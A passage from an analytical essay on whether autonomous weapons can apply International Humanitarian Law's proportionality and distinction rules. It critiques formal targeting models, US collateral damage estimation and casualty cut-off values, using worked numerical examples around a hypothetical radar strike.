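In *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023) start from NATO's targeting cycle, the steps staffs follow to choose targets and weapons. They note that Arkin's approach focuses more on morality than on law and doesn't connect its hand-written rules to systems that learn from data.

Their own design has two parts. The first predicts the effects of each possible attack and may use machine learning. The second applies the legal tests as explicit formulas, so an investigator can later see which tests an attack passed. A commander need not delegate all of it. She could run the other tests herself and leave only the minimising of harm to a drone, or she could use the proportionality test for advice.

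The model first lists the available decisions. Each decision *d* combines a target with a weapon, its ammunition and a method of delivery. The model removes decisions aimed at unlawful targets, then predicts the possible results *r* of each remaining decision and their probabilities. A set of functions called Φ scores each result on two values. v_MA measures how much military advantage the result provides, and v_Civ measures how well it preserves civilians' lives, health and property, so less civilian harm means a higher v_Civ. Each value can combine narrower ones, such as ground gained or disruption of the enemy's activity.

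Because nobody knows the results in advance, the model weights each score by its probability and adds them up. For a value *z* and a situation *s*, the expected score is:

ev_z(d) = Σ p(r | s, d) × v_z(r)

If a strike has a 90 percent chance of destroying a radar worth 60 points and otherwise achieves nothing, its expected advantage is 0.9 × 60 = 54. The sum includes only results whose probability exceeds a threshold *t*, which is meant to limit it to results with a reasonable chance of happening. If an engineer set *t* at 10 percent, the sum would leave out a 5 percent chance that a school bus is passing.

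Three legal tests then use these expected scores. One comes from Article 57(3), under which an attacker who can choose between targets offering a similar advantage must pick the one that endangers civilians least. The model therefore rejects a decision if another has the same ev_MA and a higher ev_Civ. Read strictly, the formula doesn't apply when the advantages are 60 and 59, so an engineer would have to decide how close counts as similar.

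The proportionality test uses a coefficient *p*, which marks the boundary between excessive and non-excessive harm. It is clearest in an earlier version by the same researchers. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, write IH for incidental harm and MA for military advantage, and call a decision legal if

IH / MA ≤ p

and illegal otherwise. The 2023 article prints the condition as ev_MA ≤ p × ev_Civ. Since v_Civ falls as harm rises, that inequality would fail an attack for offering too much advantage. This looks like a slip, because the accompanying text describes the same test as the earlier ratio.

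The remaining test covers the duty to minimise harm. It selects the decision with the largest ev_MA × ev_Civ, which amounts to the most military advantage per unit of harm. Two further filters remove decisions that violate weapons treaties or achieve less than the commander requires. The model ranks the decisions that pass all five checks by military advantage. If none passes, the weapon does not attack.

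Applied literally, this combination can needlessly block a lawful attack. Suppose a strike on the radar offers 15 points of advantage per point of harm, while a strike on a lone sentry offers 20 per point but almost no advantage in total. The radar strike fails the minimisation test because the sentry strike has the better ratio, and the sentry strike fails the commander's requirements, so the weapon does nothing. An engineer could fix this by applying the commander's requirements first.

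### The radar vehicle in numbers

To apply the model to the radar case, suppose the commander's staff score advantage from 0 to 100 and count one point of harm for each expected death. With the raid about to begin and no other radar covering that sky, they give a strike on the vehicle at the kerb 60 points for advantage and 4 for harm. The ratio of advantage to harm is 60 / 4 = 15, so the strike passes if the army requires at least 10 points of advantage for each point of harm. Kwik and colleagues divide harm by advantage instead, which gives 4 / 60, or about 0.067, below the equivalent limit of *p* = 0.1.

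If a second radar covers the same sky and the staff cut the advantage to 30, the ratio falls to 30 / 4 = 7.5 and the strike fails the test. This result is sensible because the strike would gain less.

The other tests also give sensible results here. If the munition finds an identical vehicle in an open field, the Article 57(3) test requires it to attack that one instead. If only the vehicle at the kerb is in range, but the commander could use a smaller warhead with a 90 percent chance of success and two expected deaths, the ratio becomes 54 / 2 = 27. The minimisation test then requires the smaller warhead, even though the larger one passed the proportionality test.

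But the required ratio of 10 is invented, and changing it changes the outcome:

| Situation | Advantage | Harm | Ratio | Minimum of 5 | Minimum of 10 | Minimum of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No other radar covers the sky | 60 | 4 | 15 | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| A second radar covers it | 30 | 4 | 7.5 | Passes | Fails | Fails |

The scores matter just as much, and staffs looking at the same images and expecting the same casualties could score a strike differently. Another staff might agree that the second radar makes the vehicle less valuable, but cut its score only to 50. The ratio would then be 12.5, and the strike would pass at a minimum of 10. A third staff might count each serious injury as half a point of harm. If they expected eight such injuries as well as the four deaths, harm would double to 8, and even the strike worth 60 would fail.

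A threshold also depends on the scale used to score advantage. Scoring advantage from 0 to 1,000 instead of 0 to 100 would turn a ratio of 7.5 into 75, even though the radar and the residents were the same. Someone has to choose the scale and the threshold together. Article 51(5)(b) provides neither, and it doesn't specify how much an injury counts compared with a death.

How an engineer averages uncertain harm can also determine whether a strike is allowed. Suppose the commander does not know whether the residents have left, and gives equal chances to 1 point of harm and 100. The average harm is 50.5, so an advantage of 60 gives a ratio of about 1.2, far below the threshold of 10. But Zurek and colleagues average v_Civ, which they describe as inversely proportional to harm. If an engineer took that literally, v_Civ would be 1 in one case and 0.01 in the other, averaging 0.505. Multiplying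 by 60 gives about 30, so the strike would pass. Their article leaves the exact form of the scores open, so an engineer could avoid this by averaging the harm first. But the formulas don't rule out the other order, which would allow a strike with an even chance of killing a hundred people.

### What the designers concede

Zurek and colleagues do not claim that the law contains the missing numbers. They write that all commanders would prefer five civilian deaths to ten, but that it is less clear whether a health worker's death is worse than a farmer's, or whether destroying a museum full of art is worse than destroying a hotel with guests inside. If the enemy's high command met in either building, "equally reasonable commanders might also arrive at differing conclusions" about bombing it. Under the reasonable-commander test, a commander who bombed the hotel would have to state the advantage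 and harm she anticipated, but could not be expected to say how much weight she gave each injured waiter.

A single value of *p* produces one answer where the law allows several. That doesn't make the weapon unlawful, because an army could choose a value that some reasonable commanders would accept. The army would still have to show that the same value remains reasonable for hotels, bridges and radars, and the 2023 article gives no value for *p* and no method for finding one.

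The researchers think the harder part is Φ, the functions that turn a predicted result into scores. They suggest that engineers could either write a formula based on factors such as the weapon's characteristics and the number of civilians nearby, or train a program to imitate the scores people give to many possible results. The researchers call this scoring the most controversial element of their approach, and they also allow for a commander to do it herself. If a machine does it, people still influence the scores indirectly by writing the formula or scoring the examples, and the article leaves open whether that amounts to human control.

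Kwik and colleagues note that lawyers often describe these assessments as "eminently qualitative and subjective in nature". They infer that the scoring can be less transparent than the legal tests, so an opaque neural network might do it. But transparency matters more in the scoring. An investigator could confirm that 60 divided by 4 exceeds 10, but could not find out why the radar was worth 60. A commander may be unable to give exact weights either, but a court can at least question her about the raid and the second radar.

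Kwik and colleagues also propose checking the predictive part of the system statistically, for instance by measuring how accurate its predictions and evaluations are. This is straightforward for a predicted death toll, which investigators can compare with the number of people who died. But no later event will show whether the radar was worth 60 points, so investigators can only compare that score with the scores other people would have given.

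A related conference paper, *Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?* (2022), reports an experimental verification of a system for controlling compliance with that law. Such an experiment can test how a model operates, but the 2023 article still leaves to future work an experimental study of whether anyone can obtain Φ.

### Designs from 2025 and 2026

More recent designs keep the same basic comparison. Maathuis's 2025 paper *Agent-Based Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* proposed simulated decision-makers that calculate military advantage (MA) and collateral damage (CD) from each effect's importance and probability. An attack is proportional if MA ≥ α × CD and disproportional if CD > β × MA. The paper gives no values for the thresholds α and β, and unless an engineer matches them carefully, some attacks will meet neither condition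 or both. For example, an attack with an advantage of 10 and damage of 8 meets neither condition if both thresholds are 2, and meets both if they are 0.5.

Maathuis ran 1,000 simulated scenarios through the model, which classified 630 as proportional and 370 as disproportional. The program can therefore sort cases, but the totals depend on the scenarios and thresholds used. Maathuis reports no comparison with the decisions of officers or lawyers, and suggests adding real battlefield data and developing better evaluation methods.

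*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) simulates a person and an AI system assessing proportionality together. In its hypothetical operation, which resembles the radar case, a cyberattack would disable a coastal city's air-defence network for an hour so that aircraft could get through, but it might also cut hospitals' data links. Equations track the human's expertise, the AI's competence, their shared understanding of the situation, trust, workload and how much authority the AI has. The proportionality score stayed positive for only 44 percent of the planning period, so the model's recommendation was to delay, cancel or replan the attack.

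The score fell partly because high uncertainty made trust in the AI collapse, which reduced the AI's authority, and the model makes military advantage depend partly on that authority. This has little to do with the law, since disabling the air defences would help the aircraft just as much whether or not the planners trusted their software. Distrust might be a good reason to doubt the estimates, and so to wait. The simulation also started from assumed values, such as 0.50 for human expertise and 0.40 for AI competence, and involved no actual planners.

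Other recent work concerns software that handles legal texts. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking AI agents' actions against machine-readable legal instruments as the agents operate, and extends the idea to military mission plans. It lists empirical validation as an open question. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) is a multiple-choice benchmark that tests whether language models know military law. One question describes a target whose destruction would probably kill 15 civilians and bring a "significant" military advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the attackers take feasible precautions. A model can choose this answer by recognising the rule, without deciding whether 15 deaths would be excessive.

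None of these papers from 2025 and 2026 describes a trial with real sensors or serving commanders, or in a military exercise. Kwik and colleagues thought militaries might already be developing systems comparable to their own model, and expected any such systems to remain confidential.

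## Can a machine work out who is a civilian, how much harm to expect and what a target is worth?

The designs by Arkin, Zurek and their colleagues can all compare harm with advantage only after someone supplies three inputs: which people near the target are civilians, how many of them a weapon will probably kill, and what the army would gain. In Arkin's simulations, the designers supplied correct labels for everything on the map. A weapon in the field would have to rely on sensor readings, databases and its commander's information about the operation.

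In practice, some of the choices that go into the inputs of the three-step test are value judgments, although the test leaves the value judgment to its last step. No one could show, by finding out what happened, that a different choice would have been right.

### Why a tank is easier than a truck

A tank suits a target profile because few civilian objects look like it and it remains a military objective almost wherever it goes. Similarly, the ICRC says that a weapon that reacts to the sonar signature, shape and course of an enemy submarine is unlikely to attack a merchant ship.

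A truck that an army has requisitioned to carry soldiers to the front is much harder for a machine to classify. It is a military objective only while the army uses it that way, and a truck of the same model may be carrying a family out of the district. A camera that always recognised the make and model would still not show whether the truck was a lawful target. Other objects become targets because of how the enemy intends to use them. Sensors can find a bridge, for example, but they cannot detect that enemy forces plan to cross it.

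People are even harder to classify, because their status can change within seconds. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities, and whether they are doing so can depend on motives that video may not show. In one of the ICRC's examples, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base to sell for himself keeps his protection, but he loses it for as long as he is taking part if he steals them for the enemy.

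Soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight also become protected. A soldier putting down his rifle and raising his hands may move much like one about to raise the rifle and fire. A wounded soldier may lie still, gesture incoherently from pain or move towards the enemy's lines to get help. Even a white flag is ambiguous, because the United States and Canada regard it as an offer to negotiate, while France and Belgium regard it as surrender.

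The ICRC concludes that these classifications require "context-specific and values-based assessments" that nobody can reduce entirely to a formula. It wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons aimed at people and limit the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature.

Its examples are better evidence that status depends on context than that it depends on values. The thief's motive is a hidden fact, and states could end the confusion over white flags by agreeing on what they mean. Values matter more when the evidence is inconclusive, because the attacker then has to decide how much evidence is enough to justify an attack. That depends on how bad it is to kill a civilian by mistake compared with letting a fighter go.

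Arkin's governor forbids the robot to fire when its certainty about a target is below a threshold, τ. Raising τ from 90 to 99 percent would spare more civilians but also let more fighters escape. Better cameras would leave fewer doubtful cases, but an engineer would still have to decide where to set τ.

### Wood's defence of imperfect weapons

Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that critics have misunderstood the principle, which regulates attacks and so places duties on the people who carry them out. A bomb cannot tell a soldier from a secretary, yet armies may lawfully use bombs if they choose suitable targets. Similarly, an anti-tank weapon that sometimes mistakes a digger for a tank may be acceptable in one place and unlawful in another, because its limitations determine where a commander may use it.

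Wood also thinks that the law requires a weapon to recognise less about people than critics suppose. *Additional Protocol I* protects a soldier who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", so a weapon would have to recognise a clear signal but would not have to infer what the soldier is thinking. Machines can learn visible patterns such as dropping a rifle and raising both hands. Wood cites reports from 2015 about South Korean sentry systems that supposedly issue spoken warnings and recognise several signs of surrender. These reports are weak evidence of how a mobile weapon would perform amid smoke, panic and wounded people.

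The duty to spare the wounded covers those the attacker should recognise as out of action, so it depends partly on what the attacker can see or hear. The law expects less of the pilot of a fast jet strafing a trench than of a soldier clearing it, because only the soldier can hear screams and look before firing. Wood argues that an army still can't reduce its duties by buying weapons with poor sensors, because a weapon's limitations never excuse a breach and only restrict where a commander may use it.

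Wood suggests that, in wars where fighters wear no uniform, a weapon could hold fire until someone aims a gun at friendly troops or legally protected people. He admits that this would miss lookouts, people who direct mortar fire by phone and people who lay roadside bombs, and says that a cautious program would treat them all as civilians. Like Arkin's rule about cultural landmarks, this replaces a legal category with a condition that sensors can check, and gives up some lawful targets. This can work well for distinction, because the law never requires an army to attack every fighter it finds.

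### A cleaner with a mop

Wood's main example is an enemy command centre in a city. Besides soldiers, it usually contains five to ten civilians, such as cleaners and secretaries. Wood assumes the centre is important enough to make up to twenty civilian deaths proportionate. The attacker can drop a precision-guided bomb, which will kill everyone inside, or send in a small armed drone that recognises uniforms and weapons. The drone sometimes mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols, so the attacker expects it to kill three to five civilians.

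Wood argues that the duty to minimise harm would normally require the attacker to use the drone, because it would kill fewer civilians than the bomb. A critic might reply that the bomb's blast only happens to reach the cleaner, whereas the drone picks her out and shoots her. Wood answers that weapons are not agents, so only the commander can attack anyone, and in both cases the commander directs the attack at the command centre.

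The ICRC, by contrast, considers an autonomous weapon's use against each person or object it selects to be a separate attack. On that definition, the cleaner is herself the object of an attack.

This disagreement also applies to vehicles. If a commander sends a weapon against troop carriers in an area where she should expect civilian vehicles to trigger it, the ICRC calls the attack indiscriminate, which the law prohibits regardless of the military gain. In a similar case involving tanks and construction vehicles, Wood would weigh the expected mistakes against the value of destroying the tanks, and might allow the attack.

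Wood's comparison with the bomb is persuasive if the aim is to reduce deaths. But civilians have absolute protection from being the object of an attack, and his account makes their protection from a weapon's foreseeable mistakes a matter of degree. States have not agreed on what counts as a single attack with such a weapon, so the law does not yet settle the question.

### How a mistake about status changes the sum

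Only civilians count as harm in the proportionality test, so a civilian whom the software labels as a fighter drops out of the calculation. Suppose the radar vehicle is parked beside the apartment block and a strike would kill eight residents, four of whom are in overalls, repairing a car. The software labels those four as the radar's crew. If destroying the radar is worth 60 points and the army requires at least 10 points for each civilian death, the program calculates 60 / 4 = 15 and allows the strike. With the correct labels, it would have calculated 60 / 8 = 7.5 and rejected the strike.

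The error is larger if the program also counts killing the crew as a military advantage. At 5 points for each supposed crew member, the advantage rises to 80 and the ratio to 20. The program is then counting the four residents' deaths as military advantage instead of civilian harm. Unless someone investigates, the army's records will show four enemy dead, and nobody comparing predicted civilian deaths with recorded ones will notice the mistake.

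Human planners face the same problem. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) makes identifying the target the first step in estimating harm. The analysts who prepare the estimate must confirm that the target has been identified, but they are not responsible for identifying it. Most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets, according to operational feedback cited in a footnote, so even an excellent model of blast effects would not prevent them.

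Wood's approach at least requires a commander to include expected mistakes in the harm estimate. To do so, she has to know how often the weapon will make them where she plans to use it. She cannot work that out from a test result alone, because the number of mistakes also depends on who is there.

Suppose recognition software labels 95 percent of fighters and 5 percent of civilians as fighters. In a barracks with 100 fighters and 20 civilians, it would label 95 fighters and 1 civilian as fighters. In a market with 20 fighters and 1,000 civilians, it would label 19 fighters and 50 civilians as fighters. The software is equally accurate in both places, but civilians would make up about 1 percent of the people it labels as fighters in the barracks and 72 percent in the market.

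Engineers can reduce both error rates, because this is a prediction problem and better sensors and more data should help. But the enemy will adapt. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (2019) argues that methods of defeating battlefield sensors develop alongside the sensors, and that some are simple. Armed groups that cannot win a conventional fight have learned that looking like civilians makes them harder to target. An error rate measured before a war may therefore understate the weapon's errors once the enemy knows what it looks for.

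### How armies estimate civilian harm

The US military estimates expected civilian harm with a method called collateral damage estimation. The 2015 version shows how such a calculation works, although a classified revision has since replaced it. The analyst draws a circle around the target. Its radius comes from tables of weapon effects and also allows for the weapon missing its aim point and for errors in locating the target. If the circle contains no homes, schools or other civilian objects, the analyst rates the expected harm as low and stops. Otherwise, the analyst repeats the exercise in more detail.

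There are five levels:

1. Use one large radius that covers almost every conventional weapon in the US inventory.
2. Use a radius for precision-guided weapons in general.
3. Use the radius for the particular weapon and fuse.
4. Take account of how nearby buildings are constructed, and generally require a delayed fuse so that the bomb explodes underground or inside the target.
5. Estimate the number of civilian casualties.

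For each building or open space that the weapon would affect, the fifth level uses this formula:

casualties = (affected area in square feet / 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The population figure comes from a table of population densities for different types of building, such as apartments, schools and hospitals, during the day, at night and during special events. For people indoors, the casualty factor is 1 if any part of the building is within half the circle's radius of its center, and 0.25 if the building reaches only the outer part of the circle.

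Suppose the apartment block beside the radar is 60 feet long, 50 feet wide and four floors high, which gives 12,000 square feet of floor space. The circle covers a quarter of it, or 3,000 square feet. Suppose also that the table gives four people per 1,000 square feet at night and one by day. Because the block is only in the outer half of the circle, the analyst multiplies the number of people by 0.25. The estimate is 3 × 4 × 0.25 = 3 casualties at night and 0.75 by day, which the analyst rounds up to 1. The commander could reduce the expected harm by striking in daylight. An army may also set a casualty cut-off above which a strike needs higher approval.

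If the vehicle were parked a few feet closer, so that a corner of the block fell in the inner half of the circle, the casualty factor would rise to 1 and the night estimate would rise from 3 to at least 12, even though the real danger would not quadruple. The Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that the method is inexact and warn against presenting its result as a precise "casualty count".

A computer can easily do this geometry, and the US military already automates part of the process. For a moving vehicle, the analyst draws circles around the buildings along its possible route and treats a strike inside any circle as high risk. A loitering munition could carry the same map and hold fire whenever the vehicle entered a circle. But the map and the population table would reflect only the information available when someone loaded them, so they would not show that the residents had since fled, or that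 relatives had moved in with them.

The circle also depends on a value judgment. At the first three levels, its edge is where someone standing in the open has less than a 10 percent chance of a serious wound. If 50 people stood just outside it and each had a 5 percent chance of such a wound, the strike would be expected to seriously wound two or three of them, yet the estimate would still be "low". Testers can measure how the risk falls with distance, but someone had to decide that a risk below 10 percent was acceptable. Software could add up the small risks if an army decided to count them.

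### Deaths outside the formula

The method deliberately leaves out some direct harm. The Joint Chiefs of Staff exclude harm to passing cars and pedestrians whose presence nobody can predict with reasonable certainty, as well as harm from weapon malfunctions and from secondary explosions of things like fuel tanks and hidden ammunition. The estimate would therefore omit a school bus that happens to pull up beside the radar. Sensors on the munition might detect the bus, which is one way an autonomous weapon could improve on an estimate prepared in advance.

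Indirect harm is harder to include. If the target is a power station that serves both the army and the city, the casualty formula counts people in the part of the station that the weapon reaches, but not hospital patients across the city who die when the electricity fails. The method does add specialist estimates for some effects that spread beyond the blast, including toxic or radioactive plumes and flooding from damaged dams and raised canals.

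An army could try to do something similar for lost power or water. It would need to know which hospitals depend on the station, how long repairs would take and whether the backup generators work. Suppose 40 patients depend on electrical equipment, there is a 20 percent chance that the backup fails, and half of them would die if it did. The expected indirect harm is 40 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 4 deaths. If the army also expects the blast to kill one worker and values the strike at 30 points, including the patients lowers the ratio of advantage to harm from 30 to 6, which is too low if the army requires at least 10.

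The ICRC reads the duty to count reasonably foreseeable harm as having no limit of distance or time. Software might help a great deal, because a model of the electricity and water networks could trace effects that a staff officer would miss under time pressure. Engineers would still have to decide how far to trace those effects. For example, when water pumps fail, people may drink from a dirty river and die of disease weeks later, unless a repair crew or an aid convoy arrives first.

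A model can give each of those outcomes a probability, but it cannot determine how probable an outcome must be to count as "reasonably foreseeable". The threshold *t* in the design by Zurek and colleagues sets such a minimum probability, and an unlikely epidemic could fall below it no matter how many people might die.

### Checking estimates against deaths

An army could check its predictions by counting the dead after each strike. Defense Daily, a US trade publication, asked about this while Lloyd Austin was defence secretary and found sharp disagreement. A Pentagon spokesman said it was generally impractical to isolate the effect of one estimation tool statistically, because civilian deaths depend on many things, including what the enemy does. The Pentagon also said it regularly updated its method using analysis of weapons and strikes.

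Larry Lewis, who had co-written a study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, replied that such statistics were practical and necessary, because predicted and actual harm differed. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting specialist who advised the Dutch organisation PAX, said that the military never checked expected deaths against actual ones, because it had stopped investigating on the ground in 2015. These statements are evidence of a problem, but the article gives no error rate, so they do not show how large the problem is or whether the estimates are usually too high or too low.

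Defense Daily also describes a March 2017 strike in which the prediction failed badly. A US aircraft bombed two snipers on the second floor of a building in Mosul, Iraq. According to the Pentagon, the bomb set off explosives that Islamic State had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days, and the officer who approved the strike did not know the civilians were inside. The investigating officer said that if the approving officer had known, he would have made a drastically different proportionality assessment and refused permission.

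The planners in Mosul did not know about the people in the building or the explosives, and their method treats secondary explosions as unpredictable. A better formula for blast damage would therefore have made little difference, and a machine with the same information could have made the same mistake. Better information might have prevented it. Garlasco mentions a project to use mobile-phone data to learn when people are in an area. When he worked on targeting in Iraq in 2003, he had to rely on old census figures.

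Regular checking would let an army correct a biased model. If 100 strikes were each expected to kill two civilians but killed 300 in total, analysts would know that their estimates for strikes of that kind were too low by a third. A more accurate model would also give commanders more freedom where the old one had overestimated the danger, as an expert quoted by Defense Daily pointed out.

Expected deaths are therefore the input that software is most likely to improve. But a learning system would need reliable records of who died. If engineers trained it on the military's own unchecked estimates, it would repeat their errors.

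### The same radar before and after the raid

Estimates of military advantage depend on the attacker's plans as well as on the target. Suppose eight aircraft are about to fly through an area that an enemy radar covers. Each has a 5 percent chance of being shot down if the radar is working and a 1 percent chance if it is not, so the expected loss is 8 × 0.05 = 0.4 aircraft with the radar and 8 × 0.01 = 0.08 without it. Destroying the radar before the raid therefore reduces the expected loss by 0.32 aircraft and makes the raid more likely to succeed.

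Destroying the same radar an hour after the aircraft have landed no longer helps them, but it may help a later raid. If the next raid is tomorrow, the strike could be worth nearly as much as before. If nobody has planned one, the gain may be too speculative to count.

The munition cannot detect this difference from the radar, which has the same shape and sends out the same signal before and after the raid. It would need the timetable and notice of any cancellation. A commander could program the strike's value to fall from 60 points to 10 at two in the morning, when the aircraft should be home. But if bad weather grounded them at midnight and the munition had no radio link, it would keep using 60 until two.

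Military advantage can also determine whether something is a lawful target. The ICRC reads the treaty definition to mean that an object is not a military objective if destroying it no longer offers a definite military advantage. This matters most for objects such as a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross. If the forces turn back and are unlikely to return, the bridge may become a civilian object again without any visible change. A program therefore cannot always decide whether something is a lawful target before it assesses the military value of destroying it.

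Parts of the estimate are ordinary predictions. An air force can compare the forecast chance of losing an aircraft with its actual losses, and software could improve the forecast. But someone must still decide how much value to place on reducing expected losses by a third of an aircraft, and how much more a successful raid would add. The answers depend on whether the commander cares more about tonight's raid or about preserving missiles for next week.

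### One strike or the attack as a whole

Measuring advantage from the attack as a whole, as ten states including Germany, France and the United Kingdom want, can change the result even when everyone agrees about the facts. For example, suppose four radars cover the same sky, so the enemy can still see approaching aircraft if any one survives. Each of the first three radars destroyed brings 5 points of advantage, because the enemy has to spread its crews more thinly. Destroying all four opens the route and is worth 80 points in total. A strike on the radar beside the apartment block would probably kill four residents. Strikes on the other three would together kill one person.

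An engineer could score the strike beside the block in several ways:

| What the program compares | Advantage | Harm | Ratio | Minimum of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This strike alone | 5 | 4 | 1.25 | Fails |
| An equal share of the whole attack | 20 | 4 | 5 | Fails |
| This strike, after the other three radars are gone | 65 | 4 | 16.25 | Passes |
| The whole attack and all its expected harm | 80 | 5 | 16 | Passes |

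Looking at the strike alone ignores the reason for launching it. Giving it an equal share of the plan's value takes that reason into account, but treats the four radars as equally important even if attacking only one of them endangers residents. If each strike is instead credited with what it adds in turn, the result depends on the order of attack. When the radar beside the block is attacked last, that strike gets most of the credit because it opens the route. When that radar is attacked first, the strike gets only 5 points, although the same residents die and the army opens the same route.

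Comparing totals avoids this dependence on order, but it can hide a strike that kills many people for little gain among others that kill nobody. A program could also make the more serious mistake of crediting each of the four strikes with all 80 points, which would count the same success four times.

The ICRC lets a commander consider the larger attack only when the strikes are related, so she could not add together every useful thing a munition might do during its flight. But an engineer cannot work out from that limit how to divide 80 points among four related strikes. Sensors cannot detect whether the strikes are related either, because that depends on the commander's intent.

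## Can "excessive" be fixed as a number?

Even a weapon with accurate estimates of harm and advantage would need a limit beyond which harm is excessive. For years, the US military gave its commanders a number for this. That number covered only expected civilian casualties, whereas the limit *p* in the design by Zurek and colleagues compares harm with advantage. The history of the US number shows how an army can use such a limit, and why copying one into a weapon as the definition of "excessive" would be risky.

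### What the American number did

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3160.01* (2009), an earlier version of the US instruction on estimating collateral damage, calls the number the "noncombatant and civilian casualty cut-off value", or NCV. If a strike's expected casualties exceeded the NCV, the commander responsible for the region had to send the target to the Secretary of Defense or the president for review, unless the rules of engagement delegated the decision. In BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill*, a former official likewise said that the expected number of civilian casualties determined which level of commander had to approve the strike.

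The NCV was therefore an approval level, and strikes on either side of it could be lawful or unlawful. The Joint Chiefs of Staff state that nothing in their method increases or limits a commander's obligations under the law of war. Someone still had to judge proportionality when the estimate was below the cut-off. The method did not require an estimate for machine guns, tank guns and smaller aircraft cannon, so many attacks had no casualty figure to compare with a cut-off.

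The values differed widely between campaigns. Adams (2017), a US Air Force lawyer, gives 30 for the invasion of Iraq in 2003, 1 for Afghanistan in 2009 and as low as 0 for the fight against Islamic State. Nobody reads the law as allowing thirty times as many deaths in one country as in another. Adams attributes the Iraq figure to leaders giving central control of targeting a lower priority early in the war. He says the value was usually very low where the campaign depended on civilian support.

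Values also varied with the target and the strategy. Peter Gersten, a retired air force officer who helped run the campaign against Islamic State, told Defense Daily that the number for Osama bin Laden would be 30, while for a low-level commander it was typically zero. Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) linked a greater tolerance for civilian casualties to a new plan that included recapturing the Iraqi city of Ramadi and putting more pressure on Raqqa, the group's capital in Syria. According to BuzzFeed News, there was no clear-cut way to set the value, and officers often relied on their own assessments of the military objectives and the likely backlash from killing civilians. The legal test does not include backlash, although it is sensible for a government to worry about it.

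In Savage's *Q&A with the Pentagon about Battle Damage Assessments*, the Pentagon says that its standards for reducing civilian casualties are often much more restrictive than the law. A cut-off of zero civilian deaths is clearly more restrictive, because the law permits some, but a cut-off of 30 may not be. Killing 30 civilians to hit one sentry would be excessive on any sensible reading, and only the separate proportionality judgment would prevent it.

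The result also depends on who counts as a casualty. Adams imagines a bomber attacking an Islamic State weapons store in Iraq. The first strike leaves many weapons intact and one fighter badly wounded. The 2009 instruction classes wounded fighters as noncombatants, so with a cut-off of zero the crew need the Secretary of Defense's approval to strike again. They cannot get it in time, so they fly home. The fighter dies hours later, and his comrades collect the weapons.

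Adams objects that although the law forbids deliberately attacking the wounded, the proportionality rule mentions only civilians. He would stop counting wounded fighters towards the cut-off. The wording of Article 51 supports him, but the US law of war manual requires feasible precautions to protect the wounded. Under his definition, the crew could strike again without calling Washington, even with the cut-off still at zero. An engineer who programmed a cut-off into a weapon would also have to define who counts towards it.

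The Pentagon told Defense Daily that it stopped using NCVs in 2018 and removed them from its doctrine because it found them neither effective nor useful. Marc Garlasco, the former Pentagon targeting specialist, said that a broader approach called civilian harm mitigation had replaced them. It covers training, planning, investigations and amends to victims. In early 2025 the Pentagon marked its civilian harm mitigation programme for elimination, according to *The Pentagon is About to Make a Big Mistake on Civilian Harm* (Finkelstein, 2025).

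Like US forces, Israeli forces have reportedly used such numbers. Accounts of their per-strike limits in Gaza appeared in +972 Magazine in April 2024 and the New York Times in December 2024. Besides the size of any such limit, it matters whether commanders could exceed it with permission and whether anyone weighed the military gain when a strike fell below it.

### Lives and radars have no common unit

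To set a number that means "excessive", and not just "ask a superior", an army would have to compare deaths with military gains. Philosophers call two goods incommensurable when no common unit measures both. Michael Walzer thought incommensurability made proportionality hard to apply. Winter quotes him in *Autonomous Weapons in Humanitarian Law* as writing that there is "no ready way to establish an independent or stable view of the values" at stake.

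No list sets out how many lives each military gain is worth, and a commander may have no precise exchange rate of her own either. Suppose the commander in the radar case considers a strike at the kerb that would probably kill four residents. She cannot say whether destroying the radar matters more or less than their lives. If she valued the two equally, any small addition to the gain would decide her in favour of the strike. But she would probably still be undecided if the strike would also destroy the radar crew's spare generator, which suggests that she did not value them equally. A precise exchange rate might exist without her knowing it, but nobody has explained how she could find it.

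The usual reply is that people compare such goods whenever they choose between them. A parent who turns down a better-paid job to spend more time at home compares money with time without a common unit. Governments even use figures. Winter points out that in 2016 the US Department of Transportation valued a "statistical life" at 9.6 million dollars to decide how much to spend on preventing deaths. A commander who would accept four deaths to destroy the radar, but not ten, has shown roughly how much she thinks destroying it is worth.

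This reply refutes the claim that the comparison is impossible, since no commander could obey Article 51 if it were. But competent officers can choose differently, so their choices establish only a range. Suppose three of them would accept at most three, five and eight civilian deaths, respectively, to destroy the radar. A limit of five would allow strikes that the first officer would refuse and forbid some that the third would order. The army might have good reasons to choose five, but that limit would be a decision rather than a fact about the radar.

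The comparison with road safety is also weaker than it looks. The value of a statistical life puts a figure on small reductions in risk spread over many people, most of whom use the roads and benefit from the spending. But the residents beside the radar bear the whole risk and gain nothing from the raid. Winter notes that the US Environmental Protection Agency distinguishes the value of a statistical life from a value placed on an individual life.

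Harm and military gain have no common unit, so Winter suggests measuring both in deaths and injuries. An army would compare the number an attack would cause with the number it would prevent. The idea comes from the legal scholars Michael Newton and Larry May, who recommend it "whenever feasible".

"Excessive" can sometimes be fixed as a number. In the earlier raid by eight aircraft, destroying the radar would reduce the expected loss by 0.32 aircraft. If each aircraft carries two people and both die when it is shot down, the strike saves 0.32 × 2 = 0.64 lives on average, far fewer than the four residents it would kill. But suppose the aircraft are going to bomb missile launchers that will otherwise kill 50 people in a city. If destroying the radar raises the raid's chance of success by 10 percentage points, the strike saves another 50 × 0.1 = 5 lives on average, for a total of 5.64, which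 is more than the four it would kill.

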